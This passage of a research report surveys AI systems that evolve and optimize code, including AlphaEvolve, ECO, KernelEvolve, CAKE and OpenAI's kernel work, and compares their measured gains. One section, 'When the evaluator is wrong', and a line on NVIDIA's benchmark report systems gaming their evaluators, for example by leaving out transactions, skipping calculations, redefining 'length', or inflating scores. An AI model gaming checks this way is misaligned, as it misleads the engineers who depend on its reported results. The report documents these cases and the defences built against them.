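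The choice of which files to merge, and when, affects both how much a database writes and how many files it has to search. Suppose a database starts with 1 GB files, merges every four into a 4 GB file, and merges every four of those into a 16 GB file. It writes each record three times. If it waited for sixteen 1 GB files and merged them all at once, it would write each record only twice. But besides the 16 GB files, a search for one record might then have to check up to fifteen 1 GB files, instead of at most three 1 GB files and three 4 GB files.

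A 20% cut could mean that Spanner now writes 8 bytes for each byte of user data instead of 10. That would reduce wear on the disks and leave them more time for other work. But Google doesn't say whether reading became slower, whether outdated records now take up more space, or whether it measured the 20% in a test or in live databases. Without those details, we can't tell whether the new rule is better overall or just gives up some reading speed to write less.

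### ECO: a few known fixes in thousands of places

AlphaEvolve tries thousands of edits in one place. ECO, short for Engine for Code Optimization, applies a limited set of known fixes in thousands of places. It doesn't use evolutionary search. Lin, Maas and colleagues (2025), in *ECO*, a paper they have since updated, explain how it works:

1. ECO searches Google's past code changes for those that improved performance, and builds a database of the inefficiencies they fixed.
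2. Measurements from across the fleet show which functions use the most processor time.
3. ECO looks among those functions for code that resembles a known inefficiency.
4. A Gemini model, trained further on Google's code, writes a fix.
5. Automatic tests and a second look by the model remove many faulty edits. The engineers responsible for the code then review the rest.
6. After release, Google monitors the effect and can reverse any change that causes trouble.

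A typical fix reserves memory for a list before the program fills it. Otherwise, when a program adds items one at a time, the list may repeatedly outgrow its memory, and each time the program has to move everything to a larger space. The fix takes one extra line if the program can work out the final length in advance. Existing tools can spot the problem in a simple loop but miss it in most other forms. Lin and colleagues tested six common forms, and the widely used tool Clang-Tidy reliably handled only one, while ECO handled all six.

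ECO has made more than 6,400 changes to Google's production code, and Google had to reverse fewer than 0.5% of them. Lin and colleagues report that it saved several hundred thousand "normalized" processor cores, each equal to one core of a standard machine. But their figures for just three kinds of edit add up to about 1.07 million cores, and they don't explain the difference, so the total is best read as a rough order of magnitude.

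Google doesn't publish the size of its fleet, so this saving is hard to compare with the scheduling rule's 0.7%. If ECO has saved 300,000 cores, for example, that would be 0.7% of a fleet of about 43 million cores, and a larger share of a smaller fleet.

The low reversal rate depends on heavy filtering. Of about 10,400 edits that ECO generated for the three kinds, fewer than half reached production.

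| Kind of edit | Edits generated | Accepted as written | Accepted after discussion | Failed automatic checks | Rejected by reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid copying data | 4,959 | 40% | 7% | 16% | 36% |
| Avoid repeated lookups | 1,421 | 5% | 10% | 37% | 47% |
| Reserve space for lists | 4,035 | 41% | 16% | 20% | 23% |

Repeated lookups were the hardest to fix because the edits were longer and small differences in order could change a program's behavior. Reviewers also made mistakes. One asked for a correct ECO fix to be replaced with a version that greatly increased processor use, and Google had to reverse the change.

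ECO's individual edits also sped up code less than an expert's did. In three small tests with Gemini 1.0 Pro, an expert made the code 3.59, 1.22 and 1.82 times as fast, while Gemini typically made it about 1.0, 1.05 and 1.2 times as fast, depending on the prompt. Lin and colleagues argue that this matters little, because ECO can cover far more code than experts have time to read. Newer models have since replaced Gemini 1.0 Pro.

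Lin and colleagues estimate that the computing for 10,000 edits would cost only about $3,000 at the public price of Gemini 3.1 Pro. This excludes reviewers' time, which they describe as a negligible addition to Google's normal workload. ECO is limited more by the supply of easy fixes. It has already dealt with many of the simple inefficiencies, and the remaining ones need larger changes, often across several files. ECO also mistakes sound code for inefficient code more often when looking for these, so the team has begun using AI agents to check each candidate before ECO tries to fix it.

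## How much is due to the search, the model and the people?

The results so far came from language models that wrote edits, a search that chose which programs to build on, and people who set up each task and checked the outcome. Gains from the model should grow as Gemini improves. Other developers can copy a search method, and people's contributions depend on how much time experts have. The available experiments suggest that how people set up a task often matters more than the details of the search, but none of them used Google's own infrastructure problems.

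### Removing one part at a time

Novikov and colleagues ran ablations on two mathematical tasks. An ablation removes one part of a system to see how much worse it performs. The first task was to find ways to multiply small matrices with fewer multiplications, which is a different problem from choosing block sizes for Gemini's kernel. The second was the kissing number problem, which asks how many spheres can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping.

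| Part removed | What AlphaEvolve did instead | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Evolution | Started every edit from the seed program | Both |
| Context in prompts | Worked without background on the problem | Both |
| Evolved prompts | Stopped improving its own prompts | Matrices |
| Whole-file editing | Changed only the function that measures a method's error | Matrices |
| Larger model | Used a single small model | Matrices |

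The results got worse each time Novikov and colleagues removed a part of AlphaEvolve. They call each part's contribution significant, but they show the results as graphs and don't state the size of each effect. They ran each setting only three times.

The test of whether evolution helps compares AlphaEvolve with a system that never builds on its own results. This comparison can't show whether AlphaEvolve needs islands and a varied database, because a much simpler search that always edited the best program so far would also build on its results.

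The matrix task also suits evolution particularly well. One of AlphaEvolve's best programs came from 15 successive changes, and a model that always started from the seed would have had to make them all in a single reply. Borg's scheduling rule, by contrast, is a four-term formula that a model could plausibly write in one attempt. Without an ablation on scheduling or tiling, we can't tell how much evolution contributed to either.

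### Evolution and repeated sampling at equal cost

The simplest alternative to evolution is repeated sampling: asking a model for many independent solutions, testing them all and keeping the best. When comparing the two methods, researchers often give each the same number of attempts. This favors evolution, because its prompts contain earlier programs, so each attempt uses more computation.

In *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) corrected for the difference in tokens per attempt. In their main experiment, an evolutionary attempt used 16,000 to 39,000 tokens and an independent sample used 4,000 to 6,000, so the same number of tokens allows about six samples for each evolutionary attempt. The IBM team tested three open-source evolutionary methods on five tasks, running each combination 40 times with 200 attempts per run, then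 repeated parts of the experiment with two other models. The table shows evolution's lead over sampling when both used the same number of tokens, with each range covering the three methods.

| Task | GPT-5-mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduling requests to language models | 0% | – | 6–15% |
| Planning data broadcasts | −1% to 5% | – | 53–59% |
| Ordering transactions | 2–4% | – | 15–25% |
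| Packing circles in a square | 1–4% | 1–7% | – |
| Heilbronn triangle problem | 23–28% | 17–26% | – |

With GPT-5-mini, evolution beat a fresh attempt by a large margin only on the Heilbronn problem, where the goal is to place points so that the smallest triangle formed by any three has as large an area as possible. Oved and colleagues suggest that a good solution to this problem leaves room for many further edits. On the other four tasks, a fresh attempt was almost as good as evolution.

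With Gemini 2.5 Flash, by contrast, evolution led repeated sampling by an average of 30% on the first three tasks, which are the closest to Google's infrastructure work. We therefore can't conclude that repeated sampling could have replaced AlphaEvolve there. The comparison also ended when the independent samples ran out, while evolution was still improving and sampling had nearly stopped improving. However, each percentage refers to a task's own score, so a 15% lead doesn't mean a 15% saving in computing.

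In *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026), evolution also did better than prompting alone at writing programs that divide a mobile network's capacity among services. Each run had 64 attempts. All three evolutionary versions kept improving, while prompting alone gained little after the first few. But the researchers matched the number of attempts, not tokens, so evolution may have used more computing power.

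In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) gave each method a budget of $20 per problem on nine mathematical problems from the AlphaEvolve white paper. Repeated sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve, an open-source evolutionary system, on four of the nine. A second simple method, which showed the model a random selection of earlier programs that had run successfully, did so on six of them. They could afford only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem, so another run might change some of these results.

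On the kissing number problem in 11 dimensions, AlphaEvolve had found an arrangement of 593 spheres, while both simple methods reached 438 and ShinkaEvolve reached 402. AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget and more expert advice, so the gap doesn't show that its search is better.

Comparing methods on only a few runs can also rank them in the wrong order. *Evolution or Illusion?* (Oved, Pony and colleagues at IBM, 2026) reports that one method came last of three on the data broadcast task with one run each, but first with 40 runs each. This makes Google DeepMind's three runs per setting seem too few, although removing a whole component probably has a larger effect than switching between similar methods.

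### How elaborate does the search need to be?

Several teams have tested searches that build on earlier results without AlphaEvolve's islands or varied database. In *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling*, Beck, Ogren and Kobren (2026) kept only the best program so far and asked a model for up to 512 edits of it in each round. They used small open models with 20 to 32 billion parameters. Their method slightly beat AlphaEvolve's published results on two of three mathematical problems and fell 4% short on the third. In circle packing, where the score is the sum of the radii, it reached 2.63598 in under five hours on eight GPUs, compared with AlphaEvolve's 2.63586. It also beat repeated sampling there, so building on the best program helped even without a varied collection.

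A much larger experiment supports the same conclusion. *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness* (Gupta, Lei and colleagues, 2026) compared 30 search designs on 12 combinations of model and mathematical problem, using more than 3.1 million model outputs. No design reliably beat a baseline that always edited the best program. Designs with the islands and MAP-Elites grid of OpenEvolve, an open-source imitation of AlphaEvolve, ranked lowest. However, each run had only 160 to 1,600 outputs, while AlphaEvolve typically uses thousands. Keeping a variety of programs may help more in a longer search, which has more time to get stuck.

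Evolutionary search is partly ordinary tuning. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) examined 121 runs of four open-source systems on 16 tasks. Adjusting numbers was the most common kind of edit, but edits that changed the algorithm's structure or made it more efficient were more likely to raise the score. In a typical run, about 30% of the lines that the model added were exact copies of lines it had deleted earlier.

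The team then took programs from the middle of runs on mathematical problems and used a standard tuning tool to test 24 settings of the numbers in each program. In 13 of 15 cases, the tuned program matched or beat the best one from the whole evolutionary run. This supports Magellan's division of work between Gemini and a tuner. It also suggests that, at least in mathematics, a tool that uses less compute could replace much of the later work in a long search.

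Changing how the model works on each candidate may help more than changing how the search picks parent programs. In *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*, Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada (2026) used agents that could run a program, read the errors and fix them before submitting it. They compared these agents with OpenEvolve, in which the model writes each edit in a single reply, using the same model and 40 million tokens for both. The agents submitted 452 circle-packing programs and reached 2.63599, while OpenEvolve produced 1,510 and reached 2.541. The agents cost more per token, but OpenEvolve still scored lower with an equal budget of about $392. The evidence comes from one problem and two runs per setting.

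### What a stronger model adds

In the white paper's ablation, AlphaEvolve did worse with only a small model. The full system had both a stronger model and a mixture of models, which adds variety, so the ablation doesn't separate the effects of the two.

Georgiev and colleagues compared a cheap model with an expensive one more directly, running 50 experiments with the cheap model and 20 with the expensive one on an inequality about how a function overlaps with shifted copies of itself. The cheap model needed about twice as many calls to reach the same quality, but it was still cheaper overall because it cost roughly 15 times less per token read and 30 times less per token written. Beating the best published result took only a few dollars' worth of calls. On a harder problem, the cheap model never found the most elaborate constructions.

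Such a result depends on how much each test costs. Suppose a call costs 20 cents with the strong model and 1 cent with the cheap one, and a search needs 1,000 calls to the strong model or 2,000 to the cheap one. If testing a candidate costs 1 cent, the search costs $210 with the strong model and $40 with the cheap one. If testing costs $5, it costs $5,200 with the strong model and $10,020 with the cheap one. Google's kernel and compiler searches need tests on real hardware or full builds of large programs, so better models could save money there even at a much higher price.

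Better models don't automatically produce better results, however, as Gemini 3 Pro's dependence on an older model's rule in the compiler work showed.

More computing can also speed up a search. Georgiev and colleagues found that searches with 20 parallel threads beat the published result much sooner than searches with two, but used more model calls in total. A company with spare machines can therefore finish a search earlier, though at a higher cost.

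### What people contributed

People set the limits on what AlphaEvolve could find in Google's infrastructure work. They framed scheduling as a packing problem, started the search from the rule already in production, and provided the simulator. They also limited the tiling search to block sizes. Experts checked the circuit and the attention code. Novikov and colleagues don't report how many hours this work took.

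The choice of what a search is allowed to change can matter more than the search itself. Gideoni and colleagues studied nine problems, including one about an inequality from Fourier analysis, where a lower value is better. AlphaEvolve had improved the best known value from 0.3523 to 0.3521, and all three of the methods they tested also reached 0.3521. The researchers then rewrote the problem to allow a larger class of functions, and all three methods reached 0.3482 on the same $20 budget. This improvement was about 20 times as large as AlphaEvolve's. Similarly, Borg's scheduling rule receives only CPU and memory figures, so AlphaEvolve could not have made it account for network use, however long the search ran.

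Advice in the prompt also makes a large difference. Georgiev and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve always did much better when the user was an expert on the problem. In one experiment, they asked it for the smallest possible Nikodym set, a set of points in a finite grid with certain lines running through it. It got stuck well short of the best known construction. When they ran the search again and told it only that a set of a certain smaller size was possible, it eventually found several sets of about that size. A company looking for a better scheduling rule usually has no such target, because nobody knows how much better a rule could be.

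Even experts need many attempts to define a task. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* describes how 11 mathematicians from outside Google created more than 2,300 AlphaEvolve experiments in three months, an average of about 210 each. A typical user ran short experiments, corrected the setup and restarted before committing to a run of several days.

These mathematicians benefited from the many months Google's own experts had spent learning how to state problems. For kissing numbers, those experts had learned to ask for a search program with a time limit instead of the arrangement of spheres itself. Google DeepMind put such lessons into an AI assistant that drafts the seed program and evaluator from a short description. The drafts were often wrong at first, but one participant said that without the assistant they "would have never really gotten anywhere."

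The study covers mathematics, where the hard part is often deciding what to measure. Engineers who want a faster kernel start with a clearer goal, but they can still choose the wrong score, as the encryption team did at first.

AlphaEvolve was autonomous only within the search. It wrote, tested and selected thousands of programs without a person judging each one. People chose the problem, defined success and decided whether to put a result into production. *AgentDiscover* (2026) describes the model in such systems as only proposing candidates inside a fixed loop that people designed. In AgentDiscover's own system, an AI agent directs the search, but a separate program still scores the results.

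### When the evaluator is wrong

A search keeps the highest-scoring candidate it finds, so even a flaw in the evaluator that few candidates exploit can decide the result. If one candidate in 1,000 exploits a flaw, a search with 5,000 candidates has a better than 99% chance of producing at least one that does. If that candidate gets the top score, the search will use it to generate more like it.

This happened in the IBM experiments, where one task was to put 300 transactions in an order that finishes them quickly. The evaluator checked that the transactions in the answer were valid but not that all 300 were there. One program included just three and got about five times the score of any complete solution. In the worst affected run, the 69 highest-scoring programs all left out transactions in this way. Only three of 120 runs had the problem, but they made one evolutionary method appear five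 times as good as repeated sampling, and its lead fell to 2% once the researchers removed the problem.

In February 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI announced an AI system that wrote GPU kernels and reported very large speedups. Outside programmers soon found that some of the kernels passed the correctness test without doing the full calculation. The system had exploited a weakness in how the evaluator handled memory. Sakana AI acknowledged the error and began strengthening the evaluator.

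Later projects have added several protections besides locked tests like MaxKernel's. Oved and colleagues reran the winning programs and counted the transactions each one placed. AlphaEvolve's interface for mathematicians includes an agent that looks for known loopholes before a search starts, though users still found new ones. In one case, AlphaEvolve wrote its own list type and changed what "length" meant for it.

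Ishibashi and colleagues had a second AI agent read every program that passed the evaluator and reject any that seemed to cheat. Without this reviewer, the highest circle-packing score was above ten billion, while the best valid score is about 2.636. The reviewer flagged 8–17% of the programs from the stronger of two models, depending on the setup, and none from the weaker one. But it did not improve the final packings, since the best results were at least as good when the team left it out and discarded every score above 3 afterward.

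If this pattern holds beyond one problem, each improvement in Gemini will require stricter evaluators, especially for searches that write whole kernels rather than just tiling rules.

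## Have other developers built the same thing?

Other developers copied AlphaEvolve's search loop within days of its announcement. Meta and OpenAI have since used AI agents to speed up the software that runs their own models, and some of their reported gains are larger than Google's. The results are hard to compare directly because some come from mathematical benchmarks, some from simulators and some from live services.

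### Public versions of the search

Google published AlphaEvolve's method but not its code. Asankhaya Sharma released a free version on 20 May 2025, six days after Google announced AlphaEvolve. In *OpenEvolve* (2025), an article about the release, Sharma reported reproducing two of AlphaEvolve's results. The project's *OpenEvolve* page advertises speedups of two to three times on real hardware, though the size of such gains depends on how slow the original code was.

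The Japanese company Sakana AI followed in September 2025 with an open-source system that needs fewer tests. Lange, Imajuku and Cetin (2025), in *ShinkaEvolve*, describe three main changes to the search:

- It favors parents that score well but have produced few children.
- It compares each new program with earlier ones and can reject near copies before testing them.
- It tracks which language model's edits improve programs most, and sends that model more requests.

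ShinkaEvolve beat AlphaEvolve's circle-packing result with 150 samples, while similar systems typically need thousands. Using fewer samples matters most when each one takes a lot of computation to test, but a circle packing takes little. Gideoni and colleagues compared methods on mathematical problems and found that repeated sampling often did as well as ShinkaEvolve.

The Brazilian financial company Inter&Co and the Federal University of Minas Gerais built a third public system. *CODEEVOLVE* (Assumpção, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) reports that the system matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine mathematical problems. It did so on three of the five with Qwen3-Coder-30B, an open-weight model that anyone can download and run, but required Gemini 2.5 for the other two.

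When CodeEvolve beat AlphaEvolve, the margins were tiny. For 26 circles in a square, CodeEvolve's total was 2.63598 and AlphaEvolve's was 2.63586, a difference of about 0.005%. CodeEvolve sometimes lost by more. On one inequality, where higher is better, its best score was 0.901 and AlphaEvolve's was 0.961.

On the 26-circle problem, CodeEvolve beat AlphaEvolve's result after about 900 calls to Qwen, which cost roughly $6. With Gemini 2.5, it took about 400 calls and $35. Assumpção and colleagues call the saving roughly an order of magnitude, but by these figures Qwen was about six times cheaper. They also compared CodeEvolve with OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve, running each on Qwen with the same budget. CodeEvolve found the best solution on six of the nine problems, but each system had only three runs, so the ranking could change.

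### From a benchmark to a fleet

Matching AlphaEvolve on a mathematical benchmark requires less than matching its deployment across Google's data centers. A computer can check a circle packing quickly, and the score is exactly what the user wants to improve. To find and deploy its scheduling rule, Google also needed records of past workloads, a simulator that predicted how real machines would behave, and control of the scheduler.

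Bin packing is the CodeEvolve task closest to Google's scheduling problem, and the results show why a company has to test on its own workloads. Assumpção and colleagues compared CodeEvolve's rules with those of EoH, an earlier system that also evolves heuristics. For bins of size 100, CodeEvolve's best results used 3.2–4.2% more bins than the theoretical minimum, and EoH's used 0.6–2.2% more. For bins of size 500, CodeEvolve did better, using 0–0.2% more than the minimum compared with 0.6–2.1% for EoH.

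Public systems can also overfit the tests that guide their searches. Pelleriti and colleagues took the best programs from runs on programming-contest problems and scored them on the contests' private tests. Two of the four systems overfit on at least 30% of their problems. On one problem, ShinkaEvolve improved its public score but lost 1,610 rating points on the private test.

### Infrastructure problems at Berkeley

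Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) at the University of California, Berkeley, tried the method on problems much closer to Google's. Their paper, *Barbarians at the Gate*, covers 11 problems in computer systems. They mainly used OpenEvolve, which has AlphaEvolve's main components but doesn't evolve its own prompts. The table covers their four detailed case studies, two of which have a second version. The total of 11 counts the two spot-instance versions separately.

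| Problem | Baseline | Result | Search time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spot instances, one region | Best published rule | 7% higher savings | 5 hours | Under $20 |
| Spot instances, several regions | Researchers' extension of that rule | 26% lower cost | 1 hour | At most $5 |
| Placing experts on GPUs | Unpublished program from a leading AI lab | Same balance, found 5 times as fast | 5 hours | Under $10 |
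| Language-model queries over tables | Best published method | Similar reuse, ordering 3 times as fast | 1 hour | Under $7 |
| Ordering transactions, online | Best published method | No improvement | Under 2 hours | Under $20 |
| Ordering transactions, offline | Same method | 34% shorter schedule | Under 2 hours | Under $20 |

None of these results comes from a live service. The paper gives conflicting figures for some of them. Its summary table lists a 2x speedup for expert placement, a 3.9x speedup for table queries, and a 20% gain for transactions. Another passage gives 48% for spot instances in several regions. The table above uses the figures from the paper's detailed account of each problem.

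#### Spot instances

Spot instances are cloud machines that a provider rents at a discount of 60–90% but can take back at any time. A customer with a deadline wants to use them as much as possible without finishing late. Each new machine takes time to set up. If setup takes 10 minutes and the provider takes the machine back after 15, the customer gets only five minutes of useful work.

Under the published rule, a job that is behind schedule takes any available spot machine, even one that is likely to disappear soon. OpenEvolve found a rule that waits when spot machines have recently been unreliable and there is time to spare.

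A 7% increase in savings is less than a 7% cut in the bill. If the published rule saved $40 on a $100 job, saving 7% more would save $42.80 and lower the bill from $60 to $57.20, or by about 4.7%. The final test used all the recorded cases, including the 30% used in the search, so only part of the test data was held out.

No published rule covered several regions, so the researchers wrote their own baseline, which tries other regions in turn. Their follow-up study, *Let the Barbarians In* (2025), reports a 17% gain on this problem instead of 26%. For the follow-up, they ran each search system three times, so the result depends less on one lucky run, but the baseline may differ.

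#### Expert placement

A mixture-of-experts model contains many sub-networks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. Some experts get far more work than others, so a company has to spread them across GPUs to keep any one GPU from slowing down the rest.

A zigzag order does this quickly. Suppose eight experts with loads of 8, 7, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 are divided among four GPUs. The first four experts go to GPUs 1 to 4 in order, and the next four go to the same GPUs in reverse order. Each GPU then has a total load of 9.

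The search started from a program by the Chinese developer DeepSeek that assigned experts one at a time and took about 540 milliseconds. The AI lab's unpublished program already used the zigzag and took 19.6 milliseconds. OpenEvolve found the same idea, applied it more widely and cut the time to 3.7 milliseconds. Gemini probably hadn't seen the lab's program in training, since it was never public.

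This makes the balancing program faster, not the model. A company that rebalanced once a minute would save 16 milliseconds each time, or less than 0.03% of each minute. Better balance could help much more. In the test, the average GPU had only 66% as much work as the busiest one, and the search did not improve that figure.

#### Queries over tables

Some databases let a user run a language model on every row of a table, for example to classify thousands of film reviews. If consecutive prompts begin with the same text, the server can reuse its earlier processing of that text. Grouping reviews of the same film and starting each prompt with the film's description therefore saves computation.

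OpenEvolve's ordering method allowed about as much reuse as the published one but ran in a third of the time. It avoids repeated counting and needs fewer rounds of splitting the table. The language model's own work stays about the same, so the benefit to a user depends on how long the ordering takes compared with that work.

#### Transactions

A database transaction is a group of reads and writes that belong together. Two transactions that use the same record can delay each other, so running them in a good order finishes the whole set sooner. In the online version of the problem, the scheduler has to choose an order quickly, without a full list of the operations in advance. OpenEvolve only reproduced the best published method, which the models had probably seen in training.

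In the offline version, the scheduler knows all the transactions and has no strict time limit. OpenEvolve's method sorts the transactions, tries each one in every position and then swaps pairs. Its schedules were 34% shorter than the published method's. However, the published method was built for the harder online version, so part of the gain comes from having more information and time.

Results were mixed on the six problems outside these case studies. After a 40-minute search, OpenEvolve found a plan for placing models on GPUs that cost 18.5% less than a published solution. It only matched the published cost of moving data between clouds. When compressing a model's weights, it produced a model similar in size to the baseline but worse at predicting text.

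### Which problems suit the method

Cheng and colleagues argue that performance problems in computer systems suit AI search for four reasons. Anyone can check an improvement by running the system on typical work. A new rule usually leaves the results correct, or any errors are easy to detect. The code that has to change is often short enough for a person to read. Researchers often have a simulator, so they can test many candidates, even if most are poor.

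Google's scheduling rule fits all four conditions, but its simulator was probably much harder to build than Berkeley's, which have 168 lines of code for expert placement and about 200 for table queries. Google's digital twin of Borg can take most of a day to produce one result. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to make simulators of complex systems that are accurate and need little computation.

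The low costs also leave out people's work. Preparing a problem took a few hours to a few days, which the reported search times exclude. The AI search automates only the design and evaluation of algorithms, which took up about 40% of research time in a survey of 31 doctoral students.

Cheng and colleagues regard their results as a lower bound, because different students used different settings and didn't tune them systematically. More careful work could well find better programs. But a single successful run can be lucky, so repeating it might give a worse result.

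### Meta's kernels for advertising models

Meta uses a similar system in production. *KernelEvolve* (2025), a paper from the company, describes the system, which writes kernels for the models that choose which ads people see. Meta has more than 1,500 such models and runs them on NVIDIA and AMD GPUs and on its own chip, MTIA. Each new kind of chip can require new versions of thousands of kernels, and an expert can take two to eight weeks to write one version.

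KernelEvolve stores its attempts as a tree and can choose the next one to build on by evolutionary search or other methods. It scores each kernel by its speed compared with code from PyTorch, a widely used AI framework, and gives incorrect kernels zero. The system can write kernels with Claude 4.5, GPT-5 or Meta's own models, so Meta doesn't need to have the best language model. MTIA's manuals are private, so none of the outside models learned to program it in training, and Meta puts the relevant instructions in the prompt.

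The system is in production, where it optimizes code that handles trillions of requests a day. Meta's *KernelEvolve* (2026), a post on the company's engineering blog, lists two production gains:

- Andromeda, an advertising model on NVIDIA GPUs, can handle over 60% more requests with the same hardware. The same work therefore needs about 38% less hardware.
- An advertising model on MTIA trains with over 25% more throughput, which cuts the time for the same training by about 20%.

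The second figure is far above Google's 1% cut in Gemini's training time, but it applies to a smaller model on a newer family of chips. Meta doesn't say how much of its total computing either model uses, so the effect of the two gains across its fleet can't be calculated.

The results for one kernel suggest why the gains vary so much. The kernel performs a convolution, which combines neighboring items in a sequence, such as a person's recent actions. Engineers already had a workaround faster than PyTorch's standard code. The table shows how many times as fast KernelEvolve's version was on the matrix shape Meta uses.

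| Chip | Compared with standard code | Compared with the workaround |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA A100 | 1.77 | 1.35 |
| NVIDIA H100 | 2.30 | 1.62 |
| AMD MI300 | 1.75 | 1.25 |
| AMD MI350 | 2.54 | 1.06 |
| Meta MTIA v3 | 6.54 | 4.71 |

The largest gain is on MTIA, where existing software is least mature. The paper's headline range for various kernels is 1.25 to 17 times, and the 17 also comes from MTIA. On the H100, much of the gain came from combining steps so that the chip no longer had to rearrange its data before and after the convolution.

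The kernel is also narrowly specialized. On one much larger shape, it took about twice as long as the workaround. Meta therefore still uses the older code whenever the new kernel would be slower. AlphaEvolve's tiling rule for Gemini, by contrast, has to work for many shapes.

For Meta, having a kernel at all can matter more than how fast it runs. Meta's advertising models use over 200 operations to prepare data, and if its MTIA chips lack a kernel for even one of them, the data preparation may have to run on separate servers. The extra network trip adds 10 to 20 milliseconds to a response that has to take less than 100 in total.

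KernelEvolve also solved all 250 problems in KernelBench, a public benchmark, and produced correct versions of 160 basic PyTorch operations on three kinds of chip. Its kernels weren't always faster than PyTorch's, and in one example its kernel for simple addition ran at only 0.7 times the speed.

Meta uses KernelEvolve as part of a wider system. Meta's *Ranking Engineer Agent (REA)* (2026) describes agents that also propose and run experiments on the advertising models themselves, while people oversee the main decisions.

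### NVIDIA's kernels

NVIDIA sells its chips to most of Google's rivals, so faster kernels from NVIDIA can help many developers. Its benchmark, SOL-ExecBench, contains 235 kernel problems from 124 AI models and scores each solution against the chip's theoretical limit. A kernel scores 0.5 if it matches the baseline and 1 if it reaches the limit. Lin and colleagues at NVIDIA report a median score of 0.732 for their own AI agent, after flagging 14.5% of its submissions as attempts to game the test.

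The scores leave plenty of room for improvement. *SOLAR* (2026), the analysis behind the limits, reports that the best running times average 10 to 36 times the limits, depending on the kind of kernel. The limits assume near-perfect use of the chip, so even the best possible kernels won't reach them.

NVIDIA and Carnegie Mellon University have also built a system that improves its own programming tools. In *CAKE* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2026), agents using GPT-5.6 Sol wrote kernels in a language that specifies exactly how the chip should do the work. A checker finds many mistakes before a kernel runs. When the same mistake keeps appearing, agents add a new check, which must pass tests on existing kernels.

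In a test with three runs of each method, agents using this language reached a median of 1.14 times the speed of a tuned baseline, compared with 0.93 times for agents writing ordinary GPU code. But the ranges overlapped, and the best run with ordinary code reached 1.15 times the baseline's speed.

The speedups in CAKE's other results depend heavily on what is timed. For a mixture-of-experts kernel, a complete call was 6.2 times as fast as with an existing library, but the work on the GPU was only 1.2 times as fast. Most of the difference came from shorter delays between steps and simpler memory handling.

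A kernel for small matrix multiplications is more comparable to Google's. CAKE cut its running time by 18–23%, a speedup of about 1.22 to 1.30 times, which is similar to that of Gemini's kernel. In a test of a whole language model on one GPU, output rose by up to 7.6%. With the model split across four GPUs, any difference was too small to measure. Ye and colleagues have offered four of their kernel changes to public libraries.

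### OpenAI's models and their own serving costs

OpenAI has reported using its models to improve the software that serves them in production. One example in *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) is a set of rules for dividing requests among a GPU's computing cores. Engineers had split requests into a fixed number of pieces, which worked poorly when the mix of long and short requests changed. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, analyzed several weeks of real traffic and wrote new rules that made token generation over 20% faster.

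OpenAI's heuristic for dividing work within an accelerator is the closest parallel to Google's rule for scheduling jobs across its fleet. In both cases, an AI system wrote the heuristic using records of real work.

Three months later, OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had autonomously rewritten production kernels. This and the model's other kernel work cut the total cost of serving by 20%. OpenAI used a separate tool to help check that the new kernels produced correct results.

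To cut total cost by 20%, the kernels would have to become 1.25 times as fast if they accounted for the entire cost, or 1.67 times as fast if they accounted for half. OpenAI doesn't give the kernels' share of the cost or describe the old kernels, so it's impossible to tell how much of the gain came from replacing poorly tuned code.

GPT-5.6 Sol also improved its draft model, a small model that predicts the next few tokens so that the large model can check them together. When the predictions are right, the large model produces several tokens in one step. Sol ran hundreds of experiments on the draft model's design and monitored its training, stepping in when hardware failed or training became unstable. This raised the efficiency of token generation by over 15%.

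These gains all concern serving, not the training of the main model. They are measured against different baselines, so adding them would be misleading. Unlike AlphaEvolve, the agent OpenAI describes doesn't use a large population of competing programs. It measures the live system, finds a weakness, changes the code and checks the whole system again. Rivals may therefore match Google's gains without copying AlphaEvolve's search method.

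### Reported gains outside Google

Companies have more reason to announce successes than failures, so the table shows what several developers have achieved rather than what a typical attempt would produce. "Test" includes simulations and measurements on real chips outside a live service.

| Developer | System | Target | Reported gain | Kind of measurement | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asankhaya Sharma | OpenEvolve | AlphaEvolve's published problems | Two results reproduced | Benchmark | May 2025 |
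| Sakana AI | ShinkaEvolve | Circle packing | Beat AlphaEvolve with 150 samples | Benchmark | September 2025 |
| Inter&Co and Federal University of Minas Gerais | CodeEvolve | Nine mathematical problems | Matched or beat AlphaEvolve on five | Benchmark | 2025 |
| UC Berkeley | OpenEvolve | Spot instances, one region | 7% higher savings | Test | October 2025 |
| UC Berkeley | OpenEvolve | Program that places experts | 5 times as fast | Test | October 2025 |
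| UC Berkeley | OpenEvolve | Program that orders tables | 3 times as fast | Test | October 2025 |
| UC Berkeley | OpenEvolve | Offline transactions | 34% shorter schedule | Test | October 2025 |
| NVIDIA | Kernel agent | 235 GPU kernel problems | Median score of 0.732 | Benchmark | March 2026 |
| Meta | KernelEvolve | Serving an advertising model | Over 60% more throughput | Production | April 2026 |
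| Meta | KernelEvolve | Training an advertising model | Over 25% more throughput | Production | April 2026 |
| OpenAI | Codex and GPT-5.5 | Dividing requests within a GPU | Over 20% faster token generation | Production | April 2026 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | Serving kernels | 20% lower serving cost | Production | July 2026 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | Draft model | Over 15% more efficient token generation | Production | July 2026 |
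| NVIDIA and Carnegie Mellon | CAKE | Small matrix multiplications | 18–23% less kernel time | Test | August 2026 |

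## What part of Google's advantage is hard to copy?

To match Google's savings, another developer needs a search method, a strong coding model, an evaluator it can trust, and enough machines for a small gain to be worthwhile. The method and the model are easy to get. The evaluator takes more work, because it has to reflect the developer's own jobs and hardware. Few companies have a fleet so large that 0.7% of it is worth tens of millions of dollars a year. Google's biggest rivals do, so these barriers mainly hold back smaller developers.

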